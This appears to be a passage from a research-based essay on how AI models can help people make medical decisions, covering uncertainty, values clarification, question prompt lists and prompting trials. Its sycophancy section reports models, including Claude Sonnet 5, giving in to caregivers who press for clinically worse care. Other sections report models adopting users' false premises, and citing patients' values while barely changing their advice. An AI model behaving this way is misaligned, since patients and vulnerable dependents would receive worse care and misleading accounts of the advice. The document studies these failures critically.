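Suppose the driver could also take an older tablet that, according to many large studies, makes 14 in 100 people drowsy. The new one makes about 12 in 100 drowsy, but the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 20. He types, "Which one is less likely to make me drowsy? Just give me the answer."

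The assistant has good reason to do as he asks. He knows how much he wants to read, and Han's experiments suggest that a range could worry him. The range may also be irrelevant to his question. Suppose the assistant considers 5, 11 and 20 in 100 equally likely to be the true rate for the new tablet. The average is 12, so his chance of drowsiness is 12 in 100, the same as if researchers had established a rate of exactly 12 in 100. If he has to choose today and cares only about avoiding drowsiness, the new tablet is the better choice whether or not he sees the range.

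But that calculation depends on how likely the assistant thinks each rate is. If 20 in 100 is as likely as the other two rates together, the average rises to 14 and the tablets are equal. An assistant that leaves out the uncertainty makes this judgment for the driver, and it also makes choices he might have made differently. He might prefer a risk that researchers know well to one that is slightly lower on a best guess. And if he can wait a month for the results of a larger trial, the uncertainty is a reason to wait.

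His instruction is also weak evidence that he wants to ignore the doubt, because he didn't know there was any when he gave it. In one experiment, people trusted information less, and used it less in decisions, when the evidence behind it was labeled poor. They reacted to information with no label much as they did to information whose evidence was labeled high quality. If the assistant doesn't warn him, the driver will probably assume the evidence is good.

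The assistant should give the answer he asked for and add one sentence about the doubt if it could change what he does. It could reply: "The new one looks slightly less likely to, at about 12 in 100 compared with 14. But its true figure could be from 5 to 20, so the older one is the safer choice if you want to be surer of the risk." He can ignore the second sentence, and the assistant shouldn't add a third unless he asks. If the new tablet's range were only 11 to 13, the assistant could leave it out.

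The assistant has more reason to include that sentence when it doubts its own answer. Someone who asks for just the answer presumably wants the right one, and he hasn't agreed to accept a guess presented as fact. If the assistant may have confused two medicines, it should say so and suggest checking the leaflet. It shouldn't add a general warning that AI can make mistakes to every reply, because the driver couldn't tell from that which answers to check.

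### A question about uncertainty

An assistant could ask users about this preference when they first set it up: "When the evidence is unsettled, how should I answer?" Each option could use the same example, so that people can see what they are choosing:

- **Best answer:** "About 12 in 100 people become drowsy." I'll mention doubt only if it could change your decision.
- **Best answer with the range:** "About 12 in 100, and probably between 5 and 20."
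- **The range and the reasons:** "About 12 in 100, and probably between 5 and 20. The studies were small and disagreed."

All three options start with a clear answer, since many people want both clarity and caveats. None lets the user hide doubts that could change a decision. The setting applies only to doubt about the figures. The assistant should mention serious doubt about its own answer whichever option the user chose.

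No published trial seems to have tested a question like this. The survey of 2,008 adults validated a questionnaire on whether people like hearing about uncertain science, but its 11 items are too many to ask before an answer about a tablet. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the expression of uncertainty among 14 preferences that an assistant might learn and remember, but it tests its assistants on simulated users based on television characters. Nobody has shown that people who choose "best answer" at setup would still want it when the answer concerns their own health.

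## Helping a person work out what matters to them

The van driver may know how often each tablet causes drowsiness, and how certain those figures are, and still not know which one to take. If the new tablet also prevented slightly fewer migraines, he would have to decide how many drowsy days he would accept to avoid one migraine. He can't get that answer from a study, but values clarification may help him work it out. In *Clarifying Values*, Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) write that what matters to a person can include practical concerns, such as whether a treatment fits around work, and religious or cultural values.

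### Implicit and explicit methods

An implicit method of values clarification gives people something to think about but doesn't ask them to respond. A leaflet might describe life after an operation in enough detail for readers to imagine it, or just encourage them to think about what matters to them. An explicit method requires people to respond, such as by filling in a worksheet or discussing their values with someone.

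Suppose a man has a slow-growing tumour and can choose surgery now or regular monitoring. The table shows how some explicit methods could present the choice to him.

| Method | Example question |
|---|---|
| Rating | From 0 to 10, how important is it to you to avoid a long recovery? |
| Ranking | Which matters most to you, and which least: living longer, staying active or avoiding treatment? |
| Point allocation | How would you divide 100 points among those three? |
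| Pros and cons | Which of these advantages and drawbacks matter to you? |
| Discrete choice | Would you prefer a treatment with better survival and a long recovery, or one with slightly worse survival and no recovery time? |
| Time trade-off | How many years of life would you give up to avoid living with incontinence? |

Someone filling in a rating scale can give everything a 10. Ranking and point allocation prevent this, because they have to put some things below others.

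### Preferences that form during the questions

These exercises seem to assume that people already have preferences and only need help expressing them. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments that cast doubt on this. When researchers asked for the same preference in logically equivalent ways, people gave systematically different answers. That would not happen if they were reporting a settled preference, so they must often have formed one while answering.

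Seriously ill patients face many decisions for the first time. *Patient participation in palliative care decisions*, an observational study of consultations, reports that most patients arrived without preferences about their treatment options and formed them while talking to staff, who often phrased their own recommendations as suggestions or questions.

Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, tested how easily a form can influence people's choices about their care. An advance directive records what care a person wants if they become unable to decide. The researchers randomly assigned 132 patients with incurable chest diseases to one of three versions of a legally valid directive. All three offered the same options, but one had comfort care already marked, one had life extension marked, and the third had nothing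 marked.

Among the 94 patients in the main analysis, 77% chose comfort care when it was already marked on the form, 61% when nothing was marked, and 43% when life extension was marked. The researchers then told patients about the marked boxes and offered to let them change their answers. Two asked to reconsider, but neither changed their treatment choices. A larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), found a similar pattern among 264 patients who returned valid forms, with 64%, 50% and 38% choosing comfort care under the same three conditions.

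Many patients had a preference of their own, since 43% of those whose form had life extension already marked crossed it out. Others may have taken the mark as medical advice. Still, the pre-ticked box changed the recorded wishes of a sizeable minority.

How people are asked what matters to them can also change what seems most important. Witteman and colleagues describe a study of men deciding about prostate cancer screening. Rating and ranking increased the importance the men gave to the chance of dying, while a series of discrete choices slightly reduced the share who called that chance the most important feature. Neither exercise affected whether they intended to have the test.

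People's preferences can shift to fit a decision as they make it. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that these shifts disappeared within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. An assistant that stores a user's preferences just after a decision may therefore be storing temporary ones.

If a patient will form a preference during the conversation anyway, it is better to form it after considering all the important features of the options. But whoever writes the questions influences the result somewhat, so they should leave the answer boxes blank, describe the options evenly, and treat the answers as provisional.

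### A multicriteria analysis with invented numbers

Multicriteria decision analysis calculates how well each option fits what a person says matters to him. In this invented example, the man with the slow-growing tumour considers survival, function (what he will be able to do afterwards) and the burden of treatment. Each option has a score from 0 to 100 for each feature. Higher scores are better, so a high score for burden means the treatment is easy to live with.

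| Feature | Surgery | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 90 | 60 |
| Function | 30 | 90 |
| Burden | 20 | 80 |

The man gives each feature a weight, and the weights add up to 100%. The total for an option is each score multiplied by its weight, added together. If he gives survival 80% and the other two 10% each, the totals favor surgery:

- Surgery: (0.8 × 90) + (0.1 × 30) + (0.1 × 20) = 77
- Monitoring: (0.8 × 60) + (0.1 × 90) + (0.1 × 80) = 65

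If he gives survival 40%, function 40% and burden 20%, they favor monitoring:

- Surgery: (0.4 × 90) + (0.4 × 30) + (0.2 × 20) = 52
- Monitoring: (0.4 × 60) + (0.4 × 90) + (0.2 × 80) = 76

He doesn't need to know his weights exactly. Surgery scores higher whenever he gives survival more than two-thirds of the weight and splits the rest equally between function and burden. If he is sure that survival deserves at least 75%, he doesn't need to be more precise. If his weight for survival is close to two-thirds, the totals are nearly equal and the calculation gives him little reason to prefer either option.

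The designer's choice of features can change the result. Suppose the man rates the importance of survival at 10 and the other two features at 2 each. When those ratings are converted to percentage weights, surgery scores 71 and monitoring 67. Then suppose the designer splits burden into "time in hospital" and "recovery at home", each with the same scores as before, and the man rates both at 2. Monitoring now scores higher, 69 to 65, although his values haven't changed. In *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification*, a report for the health economics society ISPOR, van Til, Peay and colleagues (2026) say that features should not overlap, to prevent this double counting.

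The scores can also mislead, because a survival score of 90 is not a 90% chance of survival, and the gap between 90 and 60 could mean 1 or 20 extra survivors in every 100. Almost anyone will say that survival is very important, so it is more useful to ask the man whether this particular gain in survival is worth this particular loss of function. To answer that, he needs to see the actual figures before he sets his weights.

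### What the trials of these methods found

Witteman and colleagues looked for trials that tested the values exercise separately from the rest of the decision aid. They found 33 articles testing 43 explicit methods against each other, an implicit method, or no method.

In the 11 trials with usable data, explicit methods reduced the number of people whose choice conflicted with their stated values by 4 in 100 (interval 2 to 6). Across 14 trials, they lowered decisional conflict by 0.20 standard deviations (interval 0.11 to 0.29), a small effect by the usual convention. The Cochrane review found a much larger increase in choices that matched people's values, but it compared whole decision aids with usual care and mostly used a measure that also counted knowledge. Asking people about their values therefore seems to add a small benefit beyond giving them the facts.

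Multicriteria analysis did best at matching choices to values, but no method was clearly better at reducing decisional conflict. Witteman and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity between the method and the outcome measure may explain the first result. The method shows people which option fits their answers, and researchers then check whether people chose an option that fits their answers. Someone who answered carelessly and followed the result would count as a success. Even so, in the few studies that compared methods directly, people preferred to see how the options fitted their values.

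In one trial with 99 people who had advanced cancer, open discussion improved communication but did not reduce decisional conflict, and it increased distress. This is a reason not to assume that an assistant can clarify someone's values just by talking about them.

Eighteen of the 43 evaluations used hypothetical decisions, and these strongly influenced the main results, but the results for real decisions were not detectably different. Some trials didn't measure knowledge, so a few of the choices that matched people's values may have been based on a misunderstanding of the options.

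Simply telling people to think harder may achieve little. Rubin, Buehler and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, asked 199 seriously ill hospital patients about treatments they might need in future. They told one group to answer immediately while remembering a five-digit number, and the other to wait at least a minute and then explain each answer.

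The two groups made similar choices about specific treatments. For example, 59% of the quick group and 60% of the slow group would accept a breathing tube. Thinking longer did not make patients' choices fit their values better either. Among patients who said that needing constant care would be no better than death, 10% of the quick group and 32% of the slow group accepted a treatment that would leave them needing such care. The numbers were small and the difference was not statistically significant, so this is not evidence that deliberation does harm. The patients also were not given an exercise for comparing the options, which may be what makes explicit methods work.

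The ISPOR review is more cautious than Witteman and colleagues about whether these exercises work. It covers 50 studies of methods that express preferences in numbers, but only 13 compared groups, and only nine of those randomized people. The reviewers called the evidence on effectiveness limited and mixed, and found no single best method. Three studies tested adaptive conjoint analysis, in which a computer uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question. None found that it reduced overall decisional conflict more than the comparison did. This result is relevant to assistants because they can adapt their questions in a similar way.

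Van Til and colleagues' review weakens the case for choosing multicriteria analysis by default. But they did not pool the results or rate the quality of the studies, and their search ended in April 2023, so their review doesn't overturn the small average benefit found in the earlier review. Some exercises took three minutes or less, and others took half an hour or more. Users often found them complex, and only three studies let people add a feature the designer had left out.

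*Values Clarification Methods in Decision Support Tools for Lung Cancer Screening* (Crossnohere, Negash and colleagues, 2025) covers 48 studies of 32 tools that help people decide whether to have a scan for lung cancer. Thirteen tools used an explicit method for clarifying values and 13 used an implicit one, but only one of the explicit methods was based on theory. Across nine randomized trials, using a tool roughly doubled the odds of being screened (odds ratio 1.98, interval 1.21 to 3.25). If 10 people in 100 would otherwise have had the scan, about 18 would have it with a tool. Screening increased both with tools that had explicit methods and with tools that had none. This increase does not show that people chose better, because someone who fears false alarms may have good reason to decline.

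### Whether an assistant uses the values it is told

A person who has worked out what matters to them can tell an assistant, which should then adjust its advice. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether models do this, using GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since overtaken. Basu gave each model two patient cases, one in cancer care and one in cardiology. To these Basu added one of 12 statements of the patient's values, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life, or a note that the patient had stated no preference. Each model recommended care and rated how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

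The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible change. Where the values implied a direction, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in that direction, GPT-5.2's and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's did so 75% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro's did so 62.5% of the time. When the patient stated no values, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0.

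A small change is not necessarily a mistake, because some treatments are right for almost anyone with a given diagnosis. Basu did not have expert judgments of how much each recommendation should have changed, and the models rated themselves. This is a pilot study, with two cases and one answer per condition, but it does show that a sentence such as "since you value your independence" is poor evidence that the advice took independence into account.

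Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2, using the cardiology case. Having the model list the patient's values first did not help. Having it score each treatment against several criteria, much as in the multicriteria example, raised the share of changes in the right direction from 50% to 62.5%. Asking it to report its own default leanings raised the share by the same amount. Neither improvement was statistically significant.

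### When a preference leads to worse care

An assistant can also give a stated preference too much weight. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user at the expense of sound judgment. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested for it with 450 cases based on clinical guidance, in which someone asks for advice about a child, an older parent or an animal.

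Another model played the caregiver. In some conversations the caregiver expressed no preference, and in others they asked for a course of care that was worse according to the guidance. The table covers models that had answered the neutral question appropriately and shows how often they gave inappropriate advice within five replies.

| Model | No stated preference | Preference for worse care |
|---|---|---|
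| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

The models often gave good advice at first but then gave in to the caregiver. When the caregiver wanted worse care, Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of first replies, and the total rose to 42% after one follow-up message. In one conversation, it offered unnecessary acid-reducing medicine for a baby's spit-up while still stating its clinical objections.

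An AI judge produced these figures, and they may be too high. Two medical trainees reviewed a sample of the conversations and also found more failures when the caregiver wanted worse care, but they put the increase at 20 and 17 percentage points, while the AI judge put it at 47 for the same conversations. The simulated caregivers also kept pressing for what they wanted, so the study does not show how often these failures happen with real users.

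The person typing may not be the person whose values should count. In 112 of the eldercare cases, Mishra and colleagues compared an older patient asking for worse care with an adult child asking for the same thing. The preference increased failures by 35 points when it came from the patient and 33 when it came from the child. When the child wanted worse care, the models asked what the parent wanted, or suggested finding out, in only 13% of the replies where they first went wrong and 18% of the final replies in conversations where they never went wrong.

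Instructing the models to put the patient's care first while acknowledging the caregiver's preferences helped somewhat. In the children's cases where the caregiver wanted worse care and had an assigned communication style, such as stressing practical difficulties, the instruction reduced failures from 57% to 42% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The models in Basu's study changed their advice little in response to values, while those in the later study often changed it to match requests. The studies used different models and measures, so their results don't conflict. The responses may differ because a model can simply agree to a request for a particular treatment, but has to apply a value to each option. No one has compared the two directly. Until someone does, an assistant would do better to ask what a user hopes to gain or avoid than which treatment they favor.

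### An agent that draws out values

An assistant could help people form a preference as well as act on one. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) built an agent on GPT-4o to help people plan for a time when they could not make medical decisions. Fifteen people aged 40 and over told it which activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then decided whether they would want resuscitation in each of five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They saw the agent's recommendation and reasoning only after they had decided.

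Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions (87%), but in nine of those they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading its reasoning. Its recommendation matched their initial choice in only 56 decisions (75%). In those nine cases, participants may have recognized something they had overlooked, or a fluent argument may have persuaded them. The study had no comparison group and no later follow-up, so it cannot distinguish the two.

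The scenarios seem to have been useful. Nine of the 15 people revised at least one stated preference as they went along, mostly about goals of care, pain and cost. One said that small differences between scenarios could change her choice, and she would not have learned this from a multiple-choice form. Some participants thought the agent's best role was to help people clarify their values and leave the decision to them, which is a more modest task than interviewing people to predict what they would choose.

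An assistant can influence what people consider important even when it makes no recommendation. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some participants first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. The researchers had told the models to support participants' reasoning without naming values or recommending a decision.

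Afterwards, people who had talked to a model gave personal interests more priority over social ones than people who had read the list (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, but a person may make an important decision before it fades. People's opinions of the models did not predict how much their priorities shifted, so an assistant's designers can't detect this influence by asking users whether the assistant seemed fair. The participants were advising strangers, and the effect could differ when people decide for themselves.

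### Respecting values without agreeing with mistakes

The multicriteria example suggests how an assistant can respect a person's values without agreeing with a mistaken belief. The person's values determine how much weight each criterion gets, and the evidence determines how each option scores on it. If the man with the tumour says he would give up some years of life to stay active, the assistant should give function more weight. If he says that monitoring means doctors will do nothing even if the tumour grows, he is wrong about what monitoring involves. Accepting this might sound sympathetic, but it would give monitoring a false score.

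People often express a value and a belief in the same sentence. A man with cancer might say, "I don't want surgery, because cutting into a tumour makes it spread." His wish to avoid spreading the cancer is a value, but his reason is a factual claim that the assistant should check against the evidence for his tumour. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses the term "false-premise adoption" for cases where a model does not address a mistaken assumption like this. The assistant should address the claim and then ask again how he feels about surgery. He may still prefer monitoring for other reasons, and the assistant should accept that.

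It is less clear what the assistant can correct in the scores for function and burden, because they depend partly on the person's own life. The assistant can correct him about how often the appointments are, but only he can say how hard it would be to travel to the hospital every three months, or how much he would dislike it.

An assistant can be sycophantic about values as well as facts. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants that remember their users, includes exaggerated statements about values that invite the model to agree. Suppose the man says all that matters to him is living as long as possible. The assistant can take him at his word and still check what he means: "That would point to surgery, even if you could no longer do your job. Is that right?" *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that warmth and agreement are sycophantic only when they displace independent judgment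 or a correction the user needs.

Training a model only to resist its users could make it worse at taking in what they say. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that the internal components behind a model's deference to users' false claims also help it revise its answers when given new information. They recommend measuring both behaviors. Developers of an assistant that helps with decisions could test it on two variations of the same case, one in which the user holds a different value and one in which the user holds a false belief. In the first, the advice should change whenever the value favors another option. In the second, the assistant should correct the belief without changing its account of the evidence.

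## Questions the user is prompted to ask

People who know what matters to them may still not know what to ask. A man who types "Should I get a PSA test?" is unlikely to ask how often a high result turns out to be harmless, because he doesn't know that this happens. An assistant could ask him questions, or it could do something simpler and suggest questions for him to ask. He could still type whatever he likes.

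### Question prompt lists

A question prompt list is a sheet or booklet of questions that a patient may want to ask a clinician, usually given out shortly before a visit. *Optimizing the design and implementation of question prompt lists* (Ramlakhan, Dhanani and colleagues, 2023) found 57 studies of these lists from 12 countries, the earliest from 1988. In *Promoting patient participation and shortening cancer consultations*, Australian patients received a sheet of 17 questions about diagnosis, tests, treatment, prognosis and support 15 to 20 minutes before they first saw an oncologist. Some booklets for people in palliative care contain 112 questions.

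Cochrane's *Interventions before healthcare consultations for helping patients get the information they require* covers 33 randomized trials published up to 2006, with 8,244 patients. Some tested question lists and others tested coaching, in which someone helps the patient work out what to ask. In *Effectiveness of question prompt list interventions for patients with cancer*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 14 trials with 2,678 patients, excluding trials that combined a list with communication training. The table gives their pooled results in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

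| Outcome | Lists and coaching, all conditions (2007) | Lists for cancer patients (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 0.27 more (0.19 to 0.36) | 0.24 more (0.00 to 0.48) |
| Satisfaction | 0.09 higher (0.03 to 0.16) | No significant difference |
| Anxiety | 0.08 lower after the visit (0.22 lower to 0.06 higher) | 0.12 higher (0.02 to 0.22) |
| Knowledge | 0.34 lower (0.94 lower to 0.25 higher) | Not pooled |
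| Length of visit | 0.10 longer (0.05 shorter to 0.25 longer) | No significant difference |

Patients who prepare with a prompt list ask somewhat more questions, but there is no good evidence that they learn more. The confidence interval for knowledge includes both a large loss and a small gain. Decision aids do reliably raise quiz scores, probably because they contain the answers, whereas a patient with a prompt list has to get the answers from the clinician and remember them.

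Patients may need encouragement to use a list of questions. In the cancer trials, lists increased the number of questions by 0.31 standard deviations when someone explained them to the patient or the doctor encouraged their use. Lists given without either had no significant effect. The two sets of trials may have differed in other ways, and leaving out any one of six trials changed the overall conclusion about the number of questions. But other reviews also support encouragement. *Psychosocial Care for Adult Cancer Patients*, an Italian guideline, summarizes four studies of what patients remembered, two of which found an improvement when the physician endorsed the list. The review *Question prompt lists in health consultations* also recommends endorsement, although it found no consistent effect on recall, anxiety, satisfaction or the length of visits.

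The evidence on whether question lists make patients anxious is mixed. Han and colleagues found a small increase in anxiety that depended on two of the trials. According to the Italian guideline, two of nine earlier trials found less anxiety a few weeks after patients used a list. Two found more anxiety immediately after the consultation, but it had fallen within a week. A list that includes questions about dying could plausibly upset someone who had not intended to ask about it.

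### A ready-made list or one's own questions

Most of these trials compared a list of questions with routine care. An Italian trial came closer to comparing prepared questions with patients' own. In *The involvement of early stage breast cancer patients during oncology consultations* (2017), 308 recently diagnosed women received either a sheet of 50 prepared questions or an invitation to write their own list before seeing an oncologist.

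The women with the prepared sheet were less satisfied with the information they received, according to *An Electronic Health Tool to Prepare for the First Orthopedic Consultation*. Bottacini, Mazzi and Goss (2020), in *Effects of a question prompt sheet on the oncologist-patient relationship*, report that oncologists also perceived 20.6% of the women with the prepared sheet as "difficult", compared with 11.8% of those who wrote their own questions. The lower satisfaction is more worrying, because being seen as difficult does not clearly harm a patient, who may simply be asking hard questions that she needs answered.

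One possible explanation is that prepared questions crowd out the ones a patient came with. In the research on the orthopedic tool, about a quarter of patients' own questions did not fit any of three standard questions, which covered the options, their benefits and harms, and how likely those were. Many of the questions that did not fit were about the patient's current condition, such as how far their osteoarthritis had progressed. A prepared list can therefore raise subjects a patient had not considered and still miss what they most want to know.

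### A prompt list with coaching and training for doctors

*Effect of a Patient-Centered Communication Intervention on Oncologist-Patient Communication, Quality of Life* (Epstein, Duberstein and colleagues, 2017) reports on VOICE, a trial that tested giving patients much more help than a prompt list alone. It involved 38 oncologists in New York and California and 265 of their patients with advanced cancer. Half of the oncologists had 1¾ hours of training, in which actors played patients and gave the oncologists feedback. Their patients spent an hour with a coach, who used a prompt list to help them choose the most important concerns to raise at the next visit, and then had up to three follow-up calls. The other oncologists and patients had no training or coaching.

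The researchers recorded the next visit and combined four measures into one score: how actively the patient took part, how the doctor responded to emotions, how much the doctor said about prognosis and treatment choices, and how evenly the doctor presented them. The score was 0.64 standard deviations higher with the training and coaching. On average, patients made about six more contributions, such as asking a question or stating an opinion, an increase of 44%. Doctors made 1.4 more statements about prognosis and treatment choices, an increase of 38%. Of the four measures, only patients' participation showed a statistically significant increase on its own.

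More participation did not bring patients' understanding closer to their doctors'. Patients and doctors separately estimated the patient's chance of surviving two years, choosing from steps such as 90%, 75% and 50%. Their answers were at least two steps apart in 59% of cases with the intervention and 62% without it. For the chance of a cure, the figures were 39% and 44%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The intervention also had no significant effect on the patient-doctor relationship, quality of life, or the use of aggressive treatment and hospice care in the last month of life.

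Epstein and colleagues suggest that the effects may have worn off because patients lived longer than expected, and that the two regions already used relatively little aggressive treatment. A later review, *Communication interventions in adult and pediatric oncology*, praises the trial's quality but calls its results "underwhelming". Patients received both the list and coaching, and their doctors were also trained, so it is unclear how much the list contributed. The trial does show that people can ask more questions about a serious illness without understanding it measurably better.

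### Three questions and two actors

Few patients can keep 50 questions in mind during an appointment. *Three questions that patients can ask to improve the quality of information* (2011) tested a much shorter set:

1. What are my options?
2. What are the benefits and harms?
3. How likely are these?

The researchers sent two actors, unannounced and in random order, to each of 18 family doctors in Sydney. Both actors described mild to moderate depression, but only one asked the three questions. The researchers scored recordings of the 36 visits rather than relying on anyone's memory.

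When the actor asked the questions, doctors scored 21.4 instead of 16.6 on a measure of how well they communicated evidence and considered preferences (difference 4.7, interval 2.3 to 7.0). They also scored 36 instead of 25 on a separate measure of how much they involved the patient (difference 11.5, interval 5.1 to 17.8).

The same doctors saw the same complaint twice, so differences between doctors cannot explain the result. However, only one of the two actors played the patient who asked, so how each actor behaved might explain some of it. The trial covered only one condition, and because the patients were actors, it could not test whether the extra information helped anyone understand their options.

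The follow-up study *Can consumers learn to ask three questions to improve shared decision making* (Shepherd, Barratt and colleagues, 2015) tested whether real patients would use the questions. The researchers showed a four-minute video to patients in the waiting room of an Australian family planning clinic. Of the 121 who completed a questionnaire after their appointment, 69% said they had asked at least one of the questions and 29% said they had asked all three. Among those who had a decision to make, the figures were 87% and 43%. The study had no comparison group, and some patients said in interviews that they would normally have asked something similar.

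Patients asked the third question, about likelihood, least often (49 people asked it, while 66 asked about options). Two weeks later, 48% of those who tried to recall the questions remembered that one accurately, compared with 82% for the first. Users of the BRIDGE genetics chatbot likewise rarely opened the figures on cancer risk. National campaigns in England, Australia and the Netherlands have promoted the three questions, but Shepherd and colleagues say the British campaign's effectiveness is uncertain.

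### How the wording of a prompt changes a chatbot's answer

*Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* (Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to chatbots in two studies on screening for breast and prostate cancer. The studies used GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a Mistral model from early 2024. Newer models are now far more capable than all three.

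In the first study, the researchers wrote the prompts themselves. They chose six kinds of information a person needs to decide about screening, and asked for each kind with three levels of background knowledge. The table shows what they asked for in three of the six cases.

| Information needed | Little knowledge | Some knowledge | Most knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible benefits and harms | Guidance | The consequences | The benefits and harms |
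| Size of the benefit | The advantage | A probability | The absolute effect |
| Quality of the evidence | An estimate | Its reliability | The quality of the studies |

The absolute effect is the difference screening makes, such as how many fewer people in 1,000 die of the cancer. The researchers put each of the 36 prompts to each model 20 times, producing 2,160 answers. Raters who did not know the model or the prompt scored the answers on two scales. One, MAPPinfo, is a general checklist for health information that also covers things like authorship, conflicts of interest and graphics. The researchers developed the other, ebmNucleus, to focus on the facts people need for the decision.

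All three models gave better answers to more knowledgeable prompts. The researchers measured the size of this effect with partial eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for after removing the variation due to the other factors in the experiment. For the level of knowledge in the prompt, it was 0.19 on MAPPinfo and 0.75 on ebmNucleus, which measures how well the answers covered the facts needed for the decision. Even with the best prompts, ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers scored less than half of the maximum.

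### A randomized trial of the OARS rule

The prompts in the first study came from experts who knew what a good answer should contain. In their second study, run in October 2024, Rebitschek and colleagues tested what members of the public would type. They recruited 300 British adults online and randomly assigned each to one of the three models. Participants chose breast or prostate cancer screening and could send up to four prompts about it.

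Half of the participants also read a one-sentence rule called OARS, which the researchers based partly on the three questions for patients. The rule is that people need to know their Options, the Advantages and Risks of each, and "how Steady they are to happen", meaning how likely. Participants did not practice using the rule or see any examples.

Across both groups, the median prompt was seven words long, and participants sent three prompts on average. Without the rule, the answers scored about 6.5 out of 38 points (17%) on MAPPinfo and about 3.5 out of 27 (13%) on ebmNucleus.

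Answers lost points for leaving things out, including details such as authorship that chatbots seldom give, so these scores do not mean that more than 80% of the information was wrong. The instructions probably lowered the scores too, because participants had to find out about screening in general, while 18 of the 27 points on ebmNucleus depended on information about mammography or the PSA test. But a person who doesn't know the name of the test might well ask a general question in real life.

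The rule improved the answers modestly, with a partial eta squared of 0.05 on MAPPinfo and 0.04 on ebmNucleus. Among people using the same model, whether a person saw the rule accounted for 4% to 5% of the variation in scores. For two groups of equal size, this is a difference of about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with the rule would get higher-scoring answers than a randomly chosen person without it about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if the rule had no effect. The improvement did not differ significantly between the three models.

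The one-sentence rule improved the answers, but they still fell well short of the standard. Wilhelm and Rebitschek (2026), in *Generative KI und evidenzbasierte Gesundheitsinformation*, report that answers to people who had read the rule often didn't explain what the numbers referred to, whom the information applied to, or where the evidence came from. Most also gave incomplete information about uncertainty and harms.

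The rule may have had so little effect because people hardly changed what they typed. The average prompt was 8.2 words with the rule and 7.3 without it. One extra word is not enough to ask about options, advantages, risks and likelihood, although participants could spread these over several prompts. They also earned €1.30 for a survey that took about five minutes, and people facing a real decision might make more effort.

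Among those who did not see the rule, people with more education and more experience with chatbots got better answers. People who used chatbots more often for health information got worse ones, once the analysis controlled for general chatbot experience. Practice alone may not teach people what to ask, because they don't see how a poor question has worsened the answer. This might be why limited prompting skill seldom comes up in research on users. *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools* (Alon and Levkovich, 2026) found that only two of 27 studies reported it as a barrier, while 13 reported concerns about credibility and trust.

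The trial scored the answers but did not test what anyone learned from them, and a more complete answer may be harder to take in. The results also cannot show how much the rule would help with a current model. If the model already covers the options, benefits, harms and likelihoods in reply to a seven-word question, reminding users to ask about them helps less.

### Teaching people which questions to ask a chatbot

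Another approach is to teach people which questions a chatbot is suited to answer. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, tested this with Australian adults who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had no university education. They randomly assigned participants to an animation lasting 3 minutes 40 seconds, a set of seven images with the same content, or an unrelated infographic on healthy eating. The main analysis included 592 people.

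The lessons explained ChatGPT's limitations. They also distinguished general health questions, such as "What is gout?", from riskier ones that usually need clinical judgment, such as whether a particular relative should take corticosteroids for gout. Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

| Outcome | Animation | Images | Healthy eating |
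|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1 to 5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

People who saw the lessons became less willing to ask the riskier questions but remained just as willing to ask the general ones. For example, willingness to ask whether symptoms required seeing a doctor averaged 2.39 after the animation and 3.13 after the infographic.

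However, participants gave these ratings immediately after a lesson on which questions to avoid, and the knowledge quiz covered the lesson's main points. Ayre and colleagues did not observe what participants later asked, and they acknowledge that intentions may not turn into behavior. The trial also did not teach people how to check an answer.

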